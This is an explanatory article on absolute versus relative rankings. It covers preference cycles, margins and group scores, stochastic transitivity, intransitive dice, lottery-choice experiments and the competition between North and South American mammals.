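# Absolute and relative rankings: how a preference can be ordered overall and still cycle in particular contexts

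## What absolute and relative rankings are

A ranking puts things in order, such as from better to worse. In an absolute ranking, each thing has one score that doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Height works this way, since someone who is 180 cm tall is taller than someone who is 170 cm tall regardless of who else is present. In a relative ranking, the result can depend on the opponent, the other options available or the group used for comparison. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so how strong rock is depends on what it faces.

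Psychologists, economists, ecologists and sports statisticians work with comparisons between pairs, and many of their standard models assume that an absolute ranking underlies those comparisons. In *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, Klimenko (2015) points out that economists call the score behind this ranking utility, biologists call it fitness, and entropy plays the same part in thermodynamics. Klimenko wanted one vocabulary for all these fields that would also cover cases where the assumption fails.

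### Preference relations and cycles

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, which one wins or whether they tie. A season's results between football clubs make up a preference relation, and so does a list of which species displaces which. This formal notion is wider than the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y".

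A relation is transitive if A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C. "Taller than" is transitive, for example. A cycle is a loop such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single cycle makes a relation intransitive.

Ties can also make it impossible to score options consistently. Klimenko considers an employee who notices a fire at work and can call the fire service, try to put the fire out, or do nothing. The law requires the employee to call rather than do nothing. It lets the employee choose between calling and fighting the fire, and it does not require anyone to fight a fire rather than do nothing. So calling beats doing nothing, while fighting the fire ties with both. No set of scores fits these comparisons, even though they contain no loop of outright wins, because fighting the fire would need the same score as two options whose scores must differ.

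An absolute ranking gives each option one score, such that A beats B exactly when A's score is higher. Any finite set of options has such a ranking if preferences and ties are both transitive. One way to build it is to score each option by the number of others it beats. If A beats B, then A also beats everything B beats, plus B itself, so A's count is higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preference relation as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

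A relation with cycles may still have some order in it. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, an open hand that loses to all the others. If all options in a cycle count as equal, rock, paper and scissors tie, and all three rank above the open hand. Klimenko calls the resulting order the transitive closure of the original preference.

### Margins and group scores

Often there is more to record than who won. A margin is a signed number m(A,B) that gives the amount by which A beats B, and m(B,A) = −m(A,B), so a win by 4 for one side is a loss by 4 for the other. Klimenko's term is co-ranking. Take three options with these margins:

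- A beats B by 4.
- B beats C by 4.
- C beats A by 1.

The pairs cycle, so no absolute ranking exists. All the same, A looks like the strongest of the three, since it wins heavily and loses narrowly. A group score makes that impression exact. It is an option's average margin against a reference group, which here is the whole set of three, with each option counting as 0 against itself:

- A: (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = +1
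- B: (−4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 0
- C: (1 − 4 + 0)/3 = −1

The group scores put A first, B second and C last, although C beats A whenever the two meet. Both statements are true of the same nine numbers, because a group score measures how an option does on average against this group, and that average can be high even if the option loses a particular match.

The cycle sum, the total of the margins around the loop, measures how far the margins depart from a single scale. In this example, it is m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A) = 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, or −9 in the other direction. Klimenko shows that the cycle sum accounts for the whole gap between the two kinds of comparison. With three options, the difference between two group scores, taken in the direction of the loop, equals the direct margin minus a third of the cycle sum. A leads B by 4 in direct comparison and by 4 − 3 = 1 in group score. C leads A by 1 in direct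 comparison but trails by 2 in group score, since 1 − 3 = −2.

### Having an order and having additive margins

People often confuse two conditions that a set of margins can meet. The weaker condition is that the margins give an order with no cycles. The stronger condition is that they are additive, meaning that each margin equals a difference of scores: m(A,B) = r(A) − r(B).

Options can have a consistent order even when the margins between them are not differences of scores. For example, if A leads B by 2, B leads C by 2 and A leads C by 1, the order is A, B, C. If these margins were differences of scores, A would lead C by 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 1. The cycle sum is therefore 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 rather than 0.

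*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) adopts the general rule, from earlier mathematical work, that the margins on all pairs are additive exactly when the cycle sum is zero for every triple. Suppose one option, A, has the score 0 and every other option X has the score m(X,A). If the cycle sum of X, Y and A is zero, then m(X,Y) = m(X,A) − m(Y,A), which is the difference of the two scores. A cycle of outright wins cannot have a zero sum, because all its margins are positive, so additive margins always give an order. However, an order does not guarantee additive margins.

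Singh and Davidov study what happens as cyclic margins grow relative to ordinary score differences. The table below shows this for the two examples above. The first row has additive margins, and each later row adds 1 to the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle sum | Order? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | A, B, C | no |
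| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | no, A ties with C | no |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 9 | no, C beats A | no |

The average group scores over the whole set are +1, 0 and −1 in every row, so a reader can tell a perfectly additive scale from a cycle only by looking at the separate pairs.

Even additive margins fix only the differences between scores, not where zero lies, so adding 10 to every score changes no margin. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) notes that two people can therefore give identical answers to every paired question although one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. "Absolute" in "absolute ranking" means independent of the rival, not good or bad in itself.

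### The options present and the rule behind them

If only rock and paper are available, paper wins and there is no cycle. Adding scissors creates one, because the rule of the game allows it. Klimenko therefore distinguishes current transitivity, the absence of cycles among the options now present, from the transitivity of the rule that produces the preference. If the rule can never produce a cycle, no set of options will contain one, but the absence of a cycle among the present options does not mean that the rule is transitive. Klimenko calls intransitivity "potential" when the rule allows a cycle, whether or not one appears among the present options.

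Margins that give an order without being additive are potentially intransitive in this sense. Klimenko proves it by bringing in a second criterion, and the margins of 2, 2 and 1 serve to show how. Suppose they measure the quality of three products. Now let the buyer care about cheapness too, on a scale where A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 2. Cheapness by itself is perfectly additive. Adding the two sets of margins gives:

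- A over B: 2 − 1 = 1
- B over C: 2 − 1 = 1
- A over C: 1 − 2 = −1, so C beats A by 1

Each criterion orders the products without a cycle, but their sum cycles because of the quality margins. Those margins have a cycle sum of 3, and combining them with an additive criterion leaves that sum unchanged, since an additive criterion has a cycle sum of zero. If the quality margins had been 2, 2 and 4, their cycle sum would have been zero, and no additive second criterion could have produced a cycle.

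Finding no cycles in a set of data is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The rule may be unable to produce cycles, or the chosen options and criteria may just happen not to produce one. Klimenko expects that where people know only relative margins, their preferences are most likely intransitive or potentially intransitive. That is a conjecture about how common additive margins are, and the algebra does not settle it.

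### Choices that vary from trial to trial

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, and the better player sometimes loses. For such cases researchers work with P(A,B), the probability that A wins or that someone chooses A over B, and count A as at least as good as B if the probability is one half or more. Transitivity then comes in several strengths. Two matter most:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A,C) is at least 1/2.
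- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same condition, P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

The weak form requires only an order. The strong form also requires the more distant pair to give the clearer result. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) gives an example in which a person picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.6. These probabilities satisfy the weak form but violate the strong one. One possible reason is that A and C are hard to compare, so a person who values A more still often picks C.

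The usual statistical models, Thurstone and Bradley–Terry, imply both forms of transitivity because they give every option one score, and the probability of winning rises with the difference between the two scores. Cattelan illustrates the Thurstone model with 303 students in Vienna who chose between pairs of six European universities for a semester abroad. London scored 0.982 and Paris 0.561, which gives London a 66 per cent chance of being chosen over Paris. The direct count agrees well: 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. The model also puts Barcelona slightly above St. Gallen, at 0.333 against 0.325, but the students who compared the two directly favoured St. Gallen by 144 to 134. The difference in scores is well within the error of the estimates, but a mismatch like this is possible because a single score pools an option's results against all the others.

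The disagreement can also be large. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. Player 1 beats each of the others in 55 per cent of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95 per cent, so the order is 1, 2, 3, with no cycle. If everyone plays everyone equally often, fitted Elo ratings, the scores used in chess, follow the order of the players' total winning chances. The total is 1.10 for player 1 and 1.40 for player 2, so player 2 gets the higher rating, and the model wrongly predicts that player 2 will usually beat player 1. The game satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but not the strong form, which would require player 1 to beat player 3 in at least 95 per cent of games.

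Pooled data can also violate strong transitivity even if every person has a fixed and consistent order. In an experiment on snacks that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 per cent. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84 per cent. Si gives a mixture of consistent orders that produces exactly these figures: 58 per cent of people rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 3 per cent put Fruit Snacks between the two chocolates, and 39 per cent put Fruit Snacks first and disagree about the chocolates.

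A mixture of consistent orders cannot explain every pattern. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, give the test for up to five options: a mixture can produce the probabilities only if P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) never exceeds 1. For 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 the sum is 1.2, so no mixture can produce them, even though weak transitivity holds. A mixture of people with consistent orders can produce 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, where the sum is exactly 1, even though these probabilities form a cycle. So this condition and weak transitivity do not imply each other, and a cycle in group data does not prove that anyone in the group has cyclic preferences.

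Most studies test transitivity by starting from the hypothesis that it holds and looking for violations. If they find none, there may simply be too little data to detect one, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda reverses the burden of proof and asks whether the data can rule out a failure of weak transitivity. This standard is demanding. Suppose three options are compared 100 times per pair, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 60 times each. The order looks clear, but Toyoda's formula gives a test value of 4.03, below the 5 per cent threshold of about 4.23. With 61 wins in each pair, the value is 4.88 and the data pass.

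### Kinds of context

Context means whatever a comparison depends on besides the two options taken singly. It comes in four kinds.

The first is the pairing. In rock-paper-scissors, how paper does depends on the move it faces, so you can't predict the result from paper alone.

The menu is the set of options available at the moment of choice. Klimenko's employee may lawfully do nothing if the only alternative is to fight the fire. Once a telephone is within reach, doing nothing is unlawful, although the two original options have not changed. Many models assume that such effects do not occur. In the example from *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, the Bradley–Terry model requires a preference for clementines over grapefruit to stay the same whether the other items are all citrus fruits or include cheesecake. Consistent choices between pairs do not guarantee consistent choices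 across menus. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), choices that come close to moderate stochastic transitivity, a condition between the weak and the strong form, can still be inconsistent when one menu contains another.

A reference group is the set of rivals against which one takes the average. It can be the menu or a different set. A buyer in a shop, for example, can compare the models on the shelf with each other or with everything on the market. In the example with margins 4, 4 and 1, A comes first when the reference group is the whole set. If the reference group is C alone, A scores −1, B +4 and C 0, so B comes first.

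Surroundings are the remaining conditions under which the comparison takes place. A tennis player may beat a rival on clay and lose to the same rival on grass. Song and colleagues offered pairs of gambles to 20 language models and found that the probability of choosing one gamble over another shifted with the wording of the amounts, the setting that controls how random the output is, and whether the model had a record of its earlier choices.

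The distinction between absolute and relative rankings matters for rational choice because a cycle can leave no option that beats all the others. Critics conclude that someone with cyclic preferences cannot settle on anything, or will pay a trader for one swap after another. Klimenko replies that preferences between pairs do not determine what to choose when all three options are present, and proposes using the group score instead. This ends the deadlock, but the chooser must still decide how to use the scores. Klimenko gives the example of a site manager in a fire, in whose instructions fighting the fire ranks above monitoring it by 0.5, monitoring above evacuation by 1, and evacuation above fighting the fire by 2. Evacuation has the best group score, 1/3. But if the manager strikes out the worst option, fighting the fire, and compares the other two, monitoring ranks higher. Klimenko accepts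 both answers, but for different circumstances, with the second suited to a case where striking out the option also removes the danger.

Additive margins let an observer predict the result of a meeting that has never taken place. If A beats B by 4 and B beats C by 4, an additive scale predicts that A beats C by 8. In the example, C beats A by 1. An order without additivity still gives the winner but not the margin. Likewise, with probabilities, it gives the favorite but not the chance of winning. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that strong stochastic transitivity is enough to estimate winning chances well from data, while the moderate and weak forms do not permit meaningful estimates.

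## Three dice: the average gives an order, head-to-head throws give a cycle

Dice can be compared by their average throws, or by throwing two against each other many times and seeing which shows the higher number more often. The average gives each die a single score, so it always produces an order. Head-to-head throws can produce a cycle, and mathematicians call dice that do this intransitive or nontransitive.

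The simplest examples use three-sided dice, which anyone can make from ordinary ones by writing each number on two faces. Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, give these three:

- A: 2, 4, 9
- B: 1, 6, 8
- C: 3, 5, 7

The faces of each die add up to 15, so all three dice average 5. Throwing A against B gives nine equally likely pairs of faces. The table shows the winner of each pair.

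| | B shows 1 | B shows 6 | B shows 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shows 2 | A | B | B |
| A shows 4 | A | B | B |
| A shows 9 | A | A | A |

A wins five pairs out of nine, a chance of about 56 per cent. B also wins five of nine against C, because its 6 beats 3 and 5 and its 8 beats all three of C's faces. C wins five of nine against A, because its 3 beats 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat both 2 and 4. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one player picks a die and the opponent then picks another, the second player can always choose one that is more likely to win.

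If the margin is wins minus losses over the nine pairs, each die beats the next by 1, so the cycle sum is 3. Each die also loses to the remaining die by 1, so all three group scores are zero.

### When the averages differ

Raising A's 9 to 12 and B's 8 to 10 gives the dice (2, 4, 12), (1, 6, 10) and (3, 5, 7). Their averages are 6, 5.67 and 5, so A now ranks first by average, B second and C last. The cycle has not changed, and C still beats A in five of the nine pairs.

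The cycle survives because the new numbers are in the same order as the old ones. B's top face still beats everything except A's top face, whether the two are 8 and 9 or 10 and 12. *A Central Limit Theorem for Intransitive Dice* (Coelho, Franco and colleagues, 2023) points out that only the relative order of the faces affects which die is more likely to win. The average also depends on how far apart the numbers are. The next table adds up the points by which each die wins and loses over the nine pairs.

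| Match | Pairs won | Points in those wins | Pairs lost | Points in those losses | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 | 23 | 4 | 20 | +0.33 |
| B against C | 5 | 19 | 4 | 13 | +0.67 |
| C against A | 5 | 13 | 4 | 22 | −1 |

C beats A often but narrowly, and when it loses, it usually loses by a lot. The differences in the last column add up to zero, as they must for additive margins. Counting wins and losses instead gives +1 in every row, for a total of 3.

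*Intransitive Machines* (Poddiakov, 2018) makes the same point without chance. Suppose three teams of three pencils have lengths equal to the numbers on such dice, and every pencil is compared with every pencil from the other teams. "Longer than" is transitive for individual pencils, but the teams can still form a cycle in which each team's pencils are longer more often than those of the next team.

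With a suitable reference group, the average is itself a group score. *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (Polymath, 2022) shows that when a die is thrown against a standard die with one face for each number from 1 to n, its balance of wins and losses depends only on the sum of its faces. This is because the standard die's faces are evenly spaced, and a higher face beats more of them. Against a twelve-sided die numbered 1 to 12, for example, A wins 15 of the 36 pairs and loses 18, B wins 14 and loses 19, and C wins 12 and loses 21, with three ties each. That gives the order A, B, C, even though this comparison, like the head-to-head throws, ignores the size of each win.

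### Choosing between the two comparisons

The right comparison depends on what the throw decides. If players receive one pound for every point, the average matters, but if the higher number wins a fixed prize, only the chance of throwing the higher number does.

Repeated throws can remove the cycle. Suppose each player throws their die twice and adds the results, giving 81 equally likely pairs of totals. With the changed dice, A beats B by 39 to 38, B beats C by 47 to 32 and A beats C by 44 to 31, with the rest tied. This order matches that of the averages. With enough throws, the die with the higher average always becomes the favourite. If the averages are equal, however, the favourite may keep changing. Easlick (2026), in *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages*, cites a theorem by Buhler, Graham and Hales that there are sets of dice for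 which every possible pattern of winners recurs infinitely often as the number of throws grows.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give a financial example. A reward goes to whoever picks the portfolio that earns more over the next year, and there are three independent portfolios:

- P pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- Q pays $3 million for certain.
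- R pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

All three pay $3 million on average. P beats Q with probability 2/3, Q beats R with probability 2/3, and R beats P with probability 5/9. Someone who chooses P over Q and Q over R, and then relies on transitivity to choose P over R, wins that last contest only four times in nine. Butler and Pogrebna conclude that the cyclic choices are advantageous here. They acknowledge that some critics consider it unreasonable to prefer the likelier winner. That objection applies when the chooser cares how much money they get, but not when the only prize is for beating the other die.

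The cycle also doesn't prevent a choice when all three portfolios compete at once. P then comes first with probability 4/9, R with 3/9 and Q with 2/9, so P is the best choice. This fits Klimenko's reply to critics of cyclic preferences, that pairwise comparisons don't settle what to choose from all three.

Cycles of this kind also occur in games that nobody designed to produce them. *Optimal Play, Nontransitivity, and Nash Equilibria in Dice Bingo* (2026) reports a computer search of several hundred dice bingo boards that found many cyclic triples. In one triple, the boards take an average of about 11.31, 11.34 and 12.39 rolls to finish. Because the three form a cycle, the slowest board must finish ahead of one of the faster two more often than behind it. The players share a sequence of rolls, so the boards' results are not independent, which strengthens the effect.

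### How strong a cycle can be

In 1959, Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described how three independent random quantities X, Y and Z can satisfy P(X > Y) > 1/2, P(Y > Z) > 1/2 and P(Z > X) > 1/2, a result now called the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. They applied it to testing steel bars, where a randomly chosen bar of one type may usually be stronger than one of a second type, the second stronger than a third, and the third stronger than the first.

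Suppose portfolio P pays $4 million with probability p, and portfolio R pays $2 million with the same probability. Then P beats Q, and Q beats R, each with probability p. R loses to P only if R pays $2 million and P pays $4 million, which has probability p², so R beats P with probability 1 − p². Raising p makes the first two wins more likely and the third less likely, so the lowest of the three probabilities is highest when all three are equal. This happens when p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

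For any three independent quantities, the smallest of the three probabilities around the loop is at most about 0.618. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives the condition behind this limit, which Trybuła found. If x is the smallest probability and the other two, y and z, are at least 1/2, then independent quantities can produce all three exactly when x + yz ≤ 1. Since y and z are at least as large as x, x + x² must also be at most 1, which limits x to about 0.618.

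Longer cycles can be stronger. The best-known set has four six-sided dice, which the statistician Bradley Efron invented in the 1960s and Martin Gardner made popular in *Scientific American* in 1970:

- A has four 4s and two 0s.
- B has a 3 on every face.
- C has two 6s and four 2s.
- D has three 5s and three 1s.

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. A has the lowest average of the four dice (2.67) but still beats B, which beats C, the die with the highest average (3.33).

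*Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) worked out how large the smallest winning probability in a cycle can be, both for independent quantities and for quantities that may depend on each other. Later mathematicians found that the limit for n independent dice is 1 − 1/(4cos²(π/(n+2))).

| Number in the loop | Limit if independent | Limit if dependence is allowed |
|---|---|---|
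| 3 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.900 |
| growing without end | 0.750 | 1 |

The limit in the last column holds because, in any single outcome, at least one of the n wins around the loop must fail. Otherwise the first number would be larger than itself. So the n probabilities cannot add up to more than n − 1, and the smallest cannot exceed (n − 1)/n. Independent dice fall short of this limit because their throws are not coordinated.

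Efron's dice therefore form the strongest possible cycle of four. Rooney (2025) proved in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice* that, for a loop of any length, dice exist in which each beats the next with the same probability, and that this probability can be any ratio of whole numbers above 1/2 and up to the limit for that length. The limit is such a ratio only for four dice. The advantage can also be arbitrarily small. Two dice with n faces each have n² pairs of faces, so the smallest possible advantage shrinks as n grows. For every n from 7 upwards, Easlick constructs cycles of three dice in which each die has only this smallest advantage. With 100 faces, each die beats the next 50.01 per cent of the time.

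Requiring independence rules out most cyclic patterns. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that three probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 have only about a 1.1 per cent chance of forming a cycle that independent quantities can produce. The chance that all three exceed one half, and so form a cycle, is 12.5 per cent, so independent quantities can produce about one in eleven of these cycles.

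### When random dice form cycles

Efron chose the numbers on his dice carefully. When dice have random numbers instead, how often they form cycles depends heavily on how the numbers are drawn.

Suppose first that each die has n faces, and each face is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A face of 0.7 beats about 70 per cent of the faces on any other die, so the sum of a die's faces works as an absolute score. The result also depends on how the faces of one die happen to fall between those of the other, which is particular to the pairing. For large n, the difference in sums typically changes the number of winning pairs of faces by an amount of order n^1.5, while the pairing effect is of order n. For dice with 10,000 faces, that is roughly a million pairs against ten thousand. The die with the higher sum therefore almost always wins, so three random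 dice almost always have an order. Coelho and colleagues prove that the chance of a cycle tends to zero as n grows for faces drawn from any continuous distribution, as long as all the dice use the same one.

The results change if all dice must have the same sum. Conrey, Gabbard, Grant, Liu and Morrison studied such dice by computer in *Intransitive Dice* (2013). Their n-sided dice had whole numbers from 1 to n on their faces, adding up to n(n+1)/2, the same total as on a standard die. Among sets of three different seven-sided dice, 14.9 per cent formed cycles. They conjectured that as the number of faces grows, ties disappear and the share of cycles approaches 1/4.

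Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, proved this for a closely related model, in which a die is a random sequence of faces instead of a random unordered collection. The main step in the proof is to show that almost every such die beats about half of the others. The share of cycles then follows from counting the triples among a large number N of dice. In every triple without a cycle or tie, exactly one die beats both of the others. A die that beats N/2 others does this in about N²/8 triples, so about N³/8 triples have an order. There are about N³/6 triples in total, so three quarters have an order and one quarter form cycles.

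One quarter is also the largest share of triples that can form cycles in a large population. If some dice beat more than half of the others and some beat fewer, more triples are ordered and fewer form cycles. Cycles among random dice are therefore most common when every die has the same group score against the whole population.

Equal sums alone do not bring this about. Hazła and colleagues replaced the evenly spread faces with faces from some other continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and again required the sums to be equal. They proved that, under mild technical conditions, the chance of a cycle then tends to zero. A face's value in a contest is its percentile, the share of random faces that it beats. On a bell curve, a face one standard deviation above the mean is at the 84th percentile, and a face two standard deviations above it is at about the 98th. Two faces at +1 therefore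 have percentiles adding up to 1.68, while one face at +2 and one at 0 have percentiles adding up to only 1.48, although both pairs have the same sum. Dice with equal sums can thus differ in total percentile, and the die with the higher total almost always wins. With evenly spread faces, the percentile rises in a straight line with the number on the face, so dice with equal sums also have equal total percentiles. The small pairing effect decides the match only when those totals are equal.

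The figure of one quarter thus comes from a special coincidence. Hazła and colleagues find the same figure for majority votes among three candidates when every pair is almost tied. Both settings lack the differences in general strength that would otherwise settle most comparisons.

Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *The Intransitive Dice Kernel*, proved the conjecture for the original model too, and described how any fixed number of such dice fare against one another. In the limit, one can picture each die as a set of random arrows, one in each of infinitely many planes. The margin between two dice is a weighted sum of the areas of the parallelograms formed by their arrows in each plane. Each area is positive or negative depending on whether the second die's arrow lies to the left or the right of the first's, so within one plane the dice can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

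This picture gives another way to get one quarter. Turning all of one die's arrows around reverses all its results, and the reversed arrows are as likely as the originals. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing A's results gives the order B, A, C. So each of the two cycles is as likely as each of the six orders, and the cycles make up two of the eight equally likely outcomes, or one quarter.

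With four dice, the results no longer behave like independent coin tosses, which would put all four dice in an order with probability 3/8. Cornacchia and Hązła proved in *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (2020) that for dice with evenly spread continuous faces and equal sums, the probability is strictly higher. Sah and Sawhney showed that a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A is also more likely than the 1/16 that coin tosses would give. Knowing some results therefore helps predict the others, even though no die is stronger overall.

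### People choosing between lotteries

A lottery with three equally likely prizes is equivalent to a three-sided die with an amount of money on each face. Someone who always prefers the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will have cyclic preferences over some sets of these lotteries. Butler and Pogrebna designed such sets using the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox as a guide, then tested whether people's choices cycled.

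One hundred undergraduates at the University of Warwick evaluated 11 triples of lotteries. Ten triples followed the new design, and one was a control with lotteries of a type that psychologists had used before. The students chose between the lotteries in each of the 33 pairs, then ranked the three lotteries in each triple. After a separate set of risky choices, they did both tasks again. Each student played out one randomly drawn question for real money.

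The fourth triple produced the most cycles. Lottery X pays £15, £15 or £3; Y pays £10 for certain; and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. Their averages are £11, £10 and £12.33. The table compares the two simple rules with what most students chose over both rounds.

| Pair | Likelier winner | Higher average | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X (2/3) | X | Y (71.5%) |
| Y and Z | Y (2/3) | Z | Z (64.5%) |
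| Z and X | Z (5/9) | Z | X (73%) |

The majority choices form a cycle, but in the opposite direction to the one the paradox suggests. In every pair, most students chose the lottery that was less likely to pay more. Averages don't explain the choices either, since only one of the three majority choices matches them.

In this triple, 59 per cent of the sets of three choices were cyclic, compared with 26.5 per cent across the ten new triples and 6 per cent in the control. Across the new triples, about 19 per cent of the sets ran opposite to the cycle formed by picking the likelier winner in each pair, and about 7 per cent ran in the same direction.

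The overall share of 26.5 per cent proves little by itself, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so students who tossed a coin for every choice would produce 25 per cent. The repeated answers are more informative. Students gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, compared with about 125 expected from coin tossing, and 117 of those 366 (32 per cent) were cycles. The more consistent half of the students also had more cycles than the less consistent half, 6.16 against 4.63 out of a possible 20. If careless mistakes were the main cause of cycles, we would expect the less consistent half to have more.

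The rankings are evidence that the students were not just a mixture of people with different but consistent orders. In the fourth triple, only 35.5 per cent of the choices between Y and Z favoured Y, the certain £10. When students ranked all three lotteries, they put Y first 48.5 per cent of the time. If everyone had a fixed order, the second figure could not exceed the first, because anyone who ranked Y first would also prefer it to Z. The set of options seems to have affected how students compared Y with Z.

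The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that these methods do not properly separate errors from real preferences. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), he used the repeated questions to estimate how often people answer against their own preference. If such errors are independent and have probability e, a person asked the same question twice will give different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18 per cent therefore implies an error rate of 10 per cent. With an error rate for each question, he could estimate what share of people truly have each pattern of preferences.

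Much of the original finding survived. Birnbaum found convincing evidence of real cycles in three of the eleven triples, with estimated shares of 51, 34 and 38 per cent, all in the unexpected direction. The average over all triples was 18 per cent. The 51 per cent estimate, for the fourth triple, is the least secure. The model fits the other two triples well but fits this one badly, because many more students dropped the cycle in the second round than took it up. The ranking task may have led them to drop it by making them think in terms of an order.

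The idea that people choose the likelier winner had much less support. In the fourth triple, 26 students showed the opposite cycle in both rounds, and none showed the likelier-winner cycle in both. Birnbaum rejected the rule as a description of choice in all eleven triples. Regret theory, in which people weigh what they would miss by choosing wrongly, predicts cycles in the direction that the students mostly showed. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the evidence for cycles, and that the original study had taken no position on their direction. Butler and Pogrebna had noted in advance that two opposing tendencies might affect choices, since cycles in earlier experiments with similar lotteries ran against the likelier winner.

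A group result like this doesn't show whether everyone cycles occasionally or a few people cycle often. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, therefore presented each choice 60 times to each of 22 people, over 30 sessions. Seven of them showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, while most of the others gave answers consistent with an order. Fourteen of the 22 showed signs that their real preferences changed between sessions, so a person whose choices cycle over the whole experiment may still have had a consistent order on any given day.

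## North and South American mammals: stronger in general, beaten in particular

About 3 million years ago, the Isthmus of Panama joined North and South America, and land animals that had evolved separately began to cross in large numbers. Biologists call this the Great American Biotic Interchange. Mammals from the north did better. Today almost half of South America's mammal genera, or groups of closely related species, descend from northern immigrants, while few mammals of southern origin live in the temperate north.

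Klimenko (2013), in *Complex competitive systems and competitive thermodynamics*, infers that the northern fauna had a somewhat higher "competitive potential" when the continents met. This potential is a single number for each fauna, modelled on a quantity in thermodynamics, and resources flow towards the fauna with the higher number. In the 2015 article, Klimenko adds that armadillos and sloths were an exception, since they spread north and found niches there despite not seeming particularly competitive. Klimenko treats the general northern success as a matter of absolute rank and the success of armadillos and sloths as a sign of intransitivity.

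### The fossil evidence

*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry…* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) used nearly 20,000 fossil finds to test four explanations for the imbalance. Northern mammals might have crossed at a higher rate, formed more new genera after arriving, or started from a larger pool, or the southern natives might have died out faster. The rates below account for the much richer fossil record in the north, but the counts of immigrant genera in the first row do not. The Pleistocene figures stop about 126,000 years ago, before the last great extinction of large mammals.

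| | Northern mammals | Southern mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant genera on the other continent, Pleistocene | 62 | 23 |
| Crossings per genus per million years, Pleistocene | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Rate at which immigrants formed new genera, Pleistocene | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Extinction rate of natives at home, Pliocene | 0.18 | 0.32 |

A southern genus was about as likely to cross as a northern one, and the immigrants formed new genera at similar rates. The clear difference was in extinction. Southern natives died out so fast in the Pliocene, between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, that by the Pleistocene South America had only half as many native genera as North America, which left fewer to go north.

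This weakens the first half of Klimenko's reading, because a fauna can shrink without losing any contests. Most of the southern fossils come from the Pampas of Argentina, where the climate was turning cooler and drier, and where 37 per cent of genera disappeared about 3.3 million years ago, just after a meteorite struck the region. Northern immigrants may still have played a part, since native mammals had not evolved alongside northern predators such as cats and dogs and may have been easy prey. Direct competition has less support. Carrillo and colleagues cite analyses of when and how native and northern predators lived that do not support the once-standard view that the native ones, relatives of the marsupials, lost to northern rivals. A later study reports its result in its title, *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species*. In *QnAs with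 Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo said that the old account of less competitive southern mammals was oversimplified, and that the next question was what caused the extinctions.

The northern advantage also depends on the region. Fossils come mainly from temperate areas. Family trees built from the DNA of living animals reflect the tropics better, and they indicate that from about 6 million years ago animals moved north at a rate 30 per cent higher than they moved south. Of North America's living mammal genera, 37 per cent have southern ancestry if Central America is included, but only 10 per cent if it is not. Southern mammals may have done well in tropical forest and badly on cold plains.

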